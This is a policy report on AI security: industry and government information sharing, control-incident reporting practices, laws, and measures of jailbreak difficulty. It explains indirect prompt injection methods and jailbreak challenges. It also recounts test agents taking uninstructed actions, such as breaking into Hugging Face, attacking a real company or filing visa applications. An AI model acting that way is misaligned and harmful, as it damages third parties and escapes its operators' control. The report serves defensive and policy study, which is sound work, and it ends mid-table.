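The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of preparation with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers the following, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

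- flaws in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to get into or manipulate a model without permission, and the people behind them
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the members were implementing and using the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) partly answers this. It says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the shared information to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology or hacking that could be innocent or harmful.

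The update doesn't name a case. The Forum could publish how many jailbreaks its members have shared, how many worked on another member's model and how long fixes took, without revealing the jailbreaks themselves. Those figures would show whether the agreement prevents attacks or mainly helps members write guidance.

The best-documented use of the agreement is detecting adversarial distillation, in which a company sends huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model, against its terms of service, and trains its own model on the answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors.

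Developers have reason to share information about distillation because a company that spreads its questions over three models may look unremarkable to each developer. They also have a commercial reason to stop it, which they may lack for a jailbreak that harms only the public. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, raised a safety concern in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, telling Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. But competitors who cooperate against another competitor need to be careful about competition law, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share.

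The organisers of the Gray Swan competition did not give Anthropic's competitors the prompt injections that worked against Claude, but Anthropic could send them to Google through the Forum. Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models were also in the competition, are not members, and neither is xAI. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with other leading AI companies. Each additional recipient makes a leak of working jailbreaks more likely, but the customers of any company left out remain exposed.

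### The proposed centre for AI threats

Banking, water, healthcare and other industries have their own information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI security across all critical industries. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

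In February 2026, the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo under discussion between agencies. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the memo contained several options and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. In March, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, still described the centre as something the plan called for.

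IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, doubts that a new centre is necessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, know their own industries and exchange information with each other. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats. Meserole likewise advised Congress to build on existing channels, because trusted relationships take time to develop.

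Both represent organisations that a new centre might compete with, so they have an interest in the answer. The IT-ISAC's argument is also stronger for criminal use of AI than for attacks on AI systems. A hospital can act on a warning about AI-written phishing emails, but if a model obeys hidden instructions, only its developer can retrain it. A group for developers and large deployers within an existing centre might be enough if the developers joined and the centre could pass simplified warnings to everyone else.

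### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409, handles flaws in ordinary software. Its official description mentions AI because AI now finds many of those flaws. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

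AI can find software flaws faster than people can deal with the reports. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month but was getting roughly 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

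Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for this work. The agencies also want to get confirmed findings to software makers and infrastructure operators sooner, and to help them decide what to patch first.

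Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At its launch, the administration had not said how it would protect the data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). This matters because a collection of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a spy. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations set priorities. At least five private projects to help open-source maintainers also started within about two months, so several groups may now offer to coordinate the same repair with a volunteer maintainer.

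The method suits software because engineers can usually tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, and can issue a patch for others to install. Neither is usually true of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Gold Eagle could handle the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, but jailbreaks are outside its remit. The closest thing to a clearinghouse for them is the Forum's private arrangement between six companies.

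### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. The title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order had told federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov.

The practices define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or controls an operator uses to limit a task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unlike an ordinary security incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident starts with the AI system itself. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network.

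"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. As the National Law Review explains, it is therefore not a control incident when an agent emails out private files because of a prompt injection. It would be one if the agent sent the files on its own initiative to finish a task sooner. Investigators may not know at first which happened. Under the practices, they should keep the model's weights, its logs and records of the actions that safeguards blocked, and use models from a different family to check their findings.

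In some of Irregular's tests, an agent attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. These cases would be hard to classify because the agent followed the wording of its instructions but not their intention. They probably count as control incidents, since the definition includes implicit limits, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting one could argue otherwise.

A company should first notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or used, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people repairing the damage. In the Hugging Face attack, those notified would include the owners of the four accounts that OpenAI's agents used on other services. The company should also share lessons with the developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers involved.

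After making any reports the law requires, the company can voluntarily report the incident or near-miss to CAISI and the NSA. The report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. This information is probably more useful to other developers than a list of affected computers, because their agents may behave the same way on different machines.

Companies can learn from near-misses before anyone gets hurt. The unauthorised internet use that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was at least a near-miss. A prompt report could have led other developers to check their own tests, including the ones at Irregular. But a reporting scheme depends on companies recognising which warnings are important.

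Companies have less reason to report a near-miss than an incident, because a near-miss has no victim who might reveal it first. A report to CAISI may not reach other companies. Since CAISI can no longer publish its assessments, it or the NSA would have to warn other developers privately.

The National Law Review article, written by people who work for a law firm, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which may encourage companies to follow them. It also advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, to keep the findings confidential in court. That is sensible for a company that might face a lawsuit, but it could delay the timelines and transcripts that victims need.

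### Why companies hold back

Companies worry that sharing news of an attack will expose trade secrets, prompt shareholder lawsuits, reduce sales or cause antitrust trouble. They are also tempted to free-ride on the information others share.

Customer confidentiality makes sharing especially hard in AI because the best evidence of an attack is often a conversation or an agent's transcript, which may contain a customer's private files. Removing the private material takes time and may remove the text that made the attack work. The Frontier Model Forum adds that badly designed sharing schemes can accidentally trigger formal reporting duties. A company that fears this will delay sharing until its lawyers are sure it won't create such a duty.

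The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of these risks. People call it CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections:

- Companies don't break antitrust law by sharing threat information with each other.
- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
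- The public can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

Regulators also can't use the shared information against the company that provided it, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). Companies have the strongest protection against lawsuits when they share through the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels.

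The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", terms that Congress chose before modern chatbots existed. A prompt injection that steals files probably qualifies, but a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is less certain to, because nobody has broken into a computer or stolen data. CNAS points out that the government's guidance on the law, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI, and argues that the uncertainty discourages companies from sharing.

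Congress has extended the law only until 11 December 2026. It lapsed for about six weeks from the end of September 2025, and again for a few days at the start of February 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI. By early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long renewal while he seeks changes to address his free speech concerns.

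Another lapse could also affect Gold Eagle. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the administration considers the clearinghouse dependent on the law's protections. Companies have reason to hesitate before joining a scheme that will take years to develop when their legal protection lasts only a few months at a time.

### A smaller agency with more to do

Most of the government channels rely on CISA, which has lost many of its staff. In February 2026, the agency was trying to hire to fill what Cybersecurity Dive called its "depleted ranks". In June, the White House gave it new duties, including Gold Eagle and help for small infrastructure operators. If reports arrive faster than staff can check them, a company's discovery may not protect anyone in time, even if the company shares it immediately.

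CISA has also lacked its main framework for meeting with infrastructure companies, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which dated from 2006. In February, the agency was still developing a replacement. Andersen said the new framework would explicitly address cybersecurity, allow working groups on specific topics and include operators that had no clear place in the old one. These changes would be improvements, but until the framework is in place, a small utility may not know where to take a concern about an AI product.

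*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the White House had set up a new AI task force that autumn without giving CISA a visible role. CISA was still missing a month later. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. The agency still helped write the October practices, so the government has not excluded it from AI security altogether.

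Others want to give CISA a larger role. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI an official critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. AI companies would then qualify for more federal help and have an obvious place to report threats, but the change would achieve little unless Congress also funded the staff to respond to those reports.

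### Whether sharing has stopped attacks

Information sharing between industry and government failed in May 2000, when an information-sharing body for the financial industry learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. CNAS reports an estimate that the virus reached 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. An early warning might have protected some government offices, though it's impossible to know how many would have acted on it in time.

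The response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into American telephone and internet companies, is a more encouraging case. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, says cooperation between companies, the FBI and other agencies contained the hackers within the United States and produced information for 80 other countries whose networks were also targets. She credits the 2015 law with strengthening the response. However, this cooperation began after the hackers had got in, so it is evidence that sharing limits damage, not that it prevents the first break-in. The hackers also attacked ordinary networks, where defenders can search for known signs of an intruder.

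When the law lapsed in 2025, sharing temporarily lost its legal protection. A congressional staff member had predicted that expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80% to 90%, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the actual effect seems to have been limited. Companies may have relied on existing contracts, or expected Congress to renew the law soon. The short lapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the protection ended permanently, but it does suggest that the most alarming forecasts were too high.

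There is less evidence from AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. CNAS cites the case in arguing for sharing. The case shows that a developer can see attacks on other organisations that the victims may miss, which is a good reason for developers to warn them. But Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, so the case doesn't show that a warning from another company would have stopped it.

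The best example of one AI company learning from another came from a public announcement. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find the break-ins in its own test records and pause similar tests. The disclosure came too late to prevent those break-ins, but it may have prevented others. It also reached every developer at once, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum.

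## Common standards and legal duties

A warning protects only the companies that receive it. Laws, codes of practice and published descriptions of attacks can reach companies that nobody thought to warn, though usually much later. The codes and descriptions mostly help companies that already want to protect themselves. The others act only when a law or a customer requires it.

### One flaw, described four ways

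The kind of attack behind EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft's assistant, has several names. Microsoft often calls it cross-prompt injection, CAISI calls it agent hijacking, and many researchers call it indirect prompt injection. An engineer who knows only one name may miss work published under the others.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It numbers each technique and groups techniques by the attacker's aim, such as getting into a system or stealing data. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* reproduces the ATLAS entry that fits EchoLeak.

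NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants, knows and controls. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications, publishes similar lists for products built on language models and for AI agents. Engineers can use PyRIT, free testing software from Microsoft's red team, to turn a description of an attack or risk into a test.

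| Resource | How it would describe EchoLeak | What another company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Technique AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection, followed by theft of data | Look up related cases and defences |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection by someone who controls outside content and wants private data | State which attackers its product must withstand |
| OWASP lists | Prompt injection that leads to disclosure of sensitive information | Check a design before building it |
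| PyRIT | A planted message, a normal request from the user, and a check on whether data got out | Run the attack on its own product many times |

Suppose a company sells an assistant that sorts job applications. Its engineers have never heard of EchoLeak, and their product doesn't read email. But ATLAS describes the technique without tying it to one product, so they can see that a CV could carry hidden instructions too. NIST's categories help them record that the attacker controls the CV but not the model. OWASP's list should prompt them to ask why the assistant can open other applicants' files. They can then use PyRIT to plant instructions in a few hundred CVs and count how often the assistant follows them.

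An exercise at BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, began in much the same way. The participants searched ATLAS for attacks on a system that reads outside content and acts on it, found AML.T0051.001, and used the entry to decide what to build and test. This is only a classroom-sized example, but it shows people with no connection to the original discoveries using the catalogue.

People and companies outside MITRE also contribute to ATLAS. MITRE's list of ATLAS updates shows that by September 2025 the catalogue had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The security company Zenity had helped write new entries on agents, and a user had submitted one of the case studies. MITRE (2026) reported in May that a project called Secure AI had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, along with at least 10 defences and 20 case studies.

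Since September 2025, ATLAS has also labelled each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system, and "realised" means a real attacker has used it. These labels may be the most useful part of the catalogue for a small firm, because a company with two security engineers can't prepare for more than a hundred techniques at once.

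Terms are not used consistently, so two companies that both count "prompt injections" may be counting different things. Willison (2024), for example, criticised NIST's January 2024 report for treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because banning the user may stop a jailbreaker but doesn't help when the user is the victim of a hidden instruction.

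Naming an attack is also much easier than stopping it. The same NIST report concluded that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to direct or indirect prompt injection. ATLAS lists partial defences. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, connects attacks to countermeasures through the files, messages and other objects that both involve, but it shows no such objects for indirect prompt injection, and MITRE invites readers to contribute one.

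### Codes and joint guidance

A code of practice goes further than a catalogue by setting out what a company should do before anyone attacks it. The most detailed public codes for AI security are voluntary.

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to the disposal of old models and data. The code assigns separate tasks to developers, organisations that operate AI systems and those that control the data. A developer that follows the code tests a system before release, treats a major update as a new version that needs testing again, and publishes a policy for people who want to report flaws. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

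The standard's main advantage over the code may be commercial. A hospital buying an AI product can cite the standard in the contract instead of drafting its own security requirements, and the seller can give every hospital the same evidence of compliance. But neither document requires companies to get a certificate, so it is hard to tell how many follow them or how thoroughly.

Companies also write guidance together. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others founded the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Its working groups publish free advice on subjects such as checking where a model and its components came from. Google has donated material from its own security framework, so a company that can't afford a red team like Google's can still start from Google's list of risks. Membership shows interest in the coalition, but it is weak evidence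 that a company has changed a product because of the coalition's advice.

In May 2026, CISA and the NSA produced the first joint government guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026), with the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, says in its *Joint Guidance* that the guidance covers attacks on agents and harm from the agents' own behaviour, including risks that enter through components and connections to other products. The guidance addresses the organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

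This guidance is also voluntary, but companies may in practice have to follow it. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to expect rising demands from regulators and government buyers, and to keep records of how they addressed the risks. If an agent later leaks a client's files, the client's lawyer can ask why the company didn't follow the advice of six government agencies.

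### Who has to do what

The table compares three laws with the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Training "operations" are the individual calculations a developer's computers perform to train a model. The number of operations is a rough measure of how capable the model is likely to be.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main security duties | When | Highest penalty |
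|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most demanding tier for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Adversarial testing, reducing risks, protecting the model, reporting serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publishing a safety framework and following it, reporting critical incidents within 15 days | From January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
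| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Target dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

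### The European Union

The European law comes closest to requiring red teaming. It obliges developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove this duty. The transition period for models already on the market in August 2025 lasts until August 2027.

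The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta declined to sign that month, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The code also covers who does the work inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking that they have done so. The people with these jobs must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A named person who owned the risk might have stopped OpenAI's tests after its staff noticed warning signs in May 2026.

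The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, first used its new investigatory powers in the last week of August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so we can learn little about security from that larger group. A developer that sends a misleading answer risks a fine, and if its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

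Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent both companies requests about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered inadequate. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, probably because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment but reached Hugging Face doesn't clearly fit either category.

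OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to the headline of an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This is some evidence that the reporting duty works, even while lawyers argue about its limits. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it is building secure environments for its own tests, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Until those are ready, it has to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

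### The American states

California's 2025 law, SB 53, takes a lighter approach by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The attorney general can fine a company that breaks its own promises, which gives companies a reason to promise little. Publication helps counter that incentive, because customers and rivals can see which frameworks are vague.

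Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, and the break-ins during Irregular's tests probably wouldn't. If the law doesn't cover such events, it can do little to warn other companies about them.

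After amendments, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law, but it has a shorter deadline and higher fines for repeated violations. Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, which is significant because California relies mainly on the company's own account of whether it followed its framework.

Another California bill, SB 813, offered developers an incentive to have their models certified. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This could attract companies that would resist inspection. But developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general being willing to withdraw approval from bad ones.

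### The White House accord and what followed

In the one-page "super intelligence" safety accord, each company promises to monitor its models, including for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring works. The six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

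The pledge covers only the companies that sign it, and Microsoft has not signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no common auditor or single testing method. An auditor could read a company's policies for a week or attack its models for three months, and either would seem to satisfy the text. The companies promise to meet regularly and develop standards, which could eventually become law.

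On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Anthropic's agents had sent the State Department 20 incomplete applications between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton as saying that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He also said the task force was considering compulsory incident reports.

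The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael of the Defense Department, one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for warning the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, doesn't handle jailbreaks, so the new system could fill a gap if the government passes the warnings on to other developers. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

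In early December, officials and the signatories agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The dates are progress because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. But a company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has tested anything.

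### Minimum defences and punishment

Law can make an attack less profitable by forcing companies to defend themselves or by raising the attacker's expected penalty. The AI Act, the state laws and the accord deal almost entirely with defences. Older computer crime laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, set the penalties for attackers.

Varian recommended a minimum standard of care where security depends on the weakest company. The company that cares least about security is also the least likely to follow a voluntary code, which is a strong argument for making the standard mandatory.

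The size of the penalty also matters. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum of 3% is $1.2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.0025% of revenue. Suppose proper testing costs $3 million and a company that skips it has a one in five chance of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine is then $240 million under the European rule and $200,000 under California's, so a company that cared only about fines would do the testing in Europe and skip it in California. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and regulators will rarely impose the maximum, but California's fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for testing.

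Punishing attackers has the advantage of putting the burden on the people who chose to do harm, but the police have to find them, and they may live in countries that won't extradite them. Incident reports can help with both approaches, since a developer's records may show other companies what to fix and prosecutors whom to charge.

When an AI agent attacks someone without being instructed to, there may be no criminal to deter. Clayton considers the developer responsible if its product hacks a website. The task force is also considering how existing liability law might apply, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several developers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Such liability works like a minimum standard, except that a court decides after the harm what the company should have done.

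### Objections to compulsory rules

Critics say these rules produce paperwork instead of security. They have a point, since a framework can describe excellent monitoring that nobody has connected to the most dangerous tests, as happened with OpenAI's monitors before the Hugging Face attack. Keeping records that would impress a judge also doesn't make an agent able to resist an attack.

Some paperwork is still useful because a false statement in a published framework can lead to a fine, which is rarely true of an internal slide. Auditors could make these documents more reliable by trying some attacks themselves. An auditor could pick ten findings at random from those a company has marked as fixed and repeat each attack enough times to see whether it still works. If 20% of the repairs had failed, the auditor would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one that had failed. The check would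 take days rather than months and would test the part of the process that outsiders find hardest to see.

Attacks also change faster than legislators can update laws. A law requiring filters against the jailbreaks of 2023 would be nearly useless now. Existing laws mostly avoid this problem by requiring processes such as testing and reporting, rather than a particular defence. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* similarly argues for repeated red teaming throughout a system's development and use. However, process requirements are vaguer. More than a year after the EU published its code, the Commission's report on who manages risk still found that the rule on dividing responsibilities needed clarification. Regulators can reduce the vagueness by referring to a catalogue such as ATLAS, which experts can update without a vote in parliament.

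Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A $1 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $10 million. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that big companies may use safety rules as a "moat" to keep out competitors. The American laws largely avoid both problems because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

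But the same thresholds leave out most companies that build products on other companies' models, even though many prompt injection attacks succeed because of how a product uses a model. Extending the full duties to these companies would be excessive. A better rule might require only a few cheap measures, such as narrow permissions by default and an address for reporting flaws. Much of what they would need to comply, including ATLAS and PyRIT, is free.

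Companies that operate in several places also complain about conflicting rules. Suppose one event counts as reportable everywhere and a developer confirms it on 1 March 2027. The report would be due by 4 March in New York, by 6 March under the EU's code, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and by 16 March in California. The developer can meet all three deadlines fairly easily by writing one report in time for the earliest. The differing definitions are a bigger problem, because lawyers must decide three times whether an event counts, and each decision can delay the engineers who want to warn other companies.

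A single federal rule would remove some of this work, and California's law already lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If those challenges succeed before Congress passes a replacement, companies would have fewer conflicting duties, mainly because the American duties would no longer exist. The accord couldn't replace those duties because it doesn't require signatories to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

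## Measurements of how hard AI systems are to attack

Audits and minimum security standards work better when someone can measure how hard an AI system is to attack. Published measurements suggest that between 2024 and 2026 the best-defended models became much harder to attack, at least for some kinds of misuse, while other models remained easy to attack. It is much less clear that collaboration caused the improvement.

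### What the measures count

The most direct measure is the time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an early version of the company's filters. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

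The winners' average leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed. If the other 335 people spent ten hours each (an invented figure), the challenge took about 890 hours of work per universal jailbreak. An attacker who doesn't know whether he is unusually talented should expect a number closer to that than to the winners' average. Someone who reuses a finished jailbreak may still have work to do. Participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, even with graded feedback that a criminal wouldn't get. However, the filters that Anthropic put into use were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

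Testers usually measure prompt injection by the share of attempts that succeed, or by the chance of at least one success within a fixed number of attempts. Both figures depend heavily on how good the attacks are, and neither includes what an attempt costs.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that cost in dollars. The researchers, who work with the non-profit research group FAR.AI, wrote software that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as biology or hacking. Their estimate is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, for an attacker who already has their software.

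Counting the warnings an attacker sets off would account for the risk of getting caught, which the other measures leave out. But only the developer can count them, and OpenAI hasn't published its count from UK AISI's tests. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on participants in its jailbreak bounty to see how many it would catch. A published catch rate would show how much protection account bans add.

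Bounty prices are easy to find, but they are hard to interpret because each company sets its own, so they reflect its budget as well as the difficulty of the work. Anthropic's top payment in May 2025 was $26,000, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours.

None of these figures measures how hard it is to carry out a whole crime. In Anthropic's challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks contained about 70% as many relevant details as answers from a model without safeguards, partly because participants stopped once they had a passing answer. UK AISI's jailbreaks barely reduced the accuracy of the model's answers, but UK AISI warns that an answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

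Comparisons between companies may become easier. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a common framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Severity ratings would help companies agree on which jailbreaks to count, although they don't measure how hard a jailbreak is to achieve.

### Results over time

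The best-known evidence that jailbreaks have become harder comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. UK AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took them 10 minutes, because they could exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

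This is a roughly 40-fold increase, but it compares only two systems. UK AISI doesn't name them, and if they come from different developers, part of the increase would be a difference between companies. At Anthropic's rate of $520 an hour, the cost rose from about $90 to $3,600. That might deter someone who is just curious, but it is a small expense for a group trying to build a weapon. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

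Anthropic's system cards, the long documents it publishes with new models, contain the most detailed series of prompt injection measurements. The table gives the main results from the Claude Opus 5 card and from UK AISI and FAR.AI. The Claude models were tested with step-by-step reasoning on and the extra safeguards around them off.

| Tester | What it measured | Systems compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
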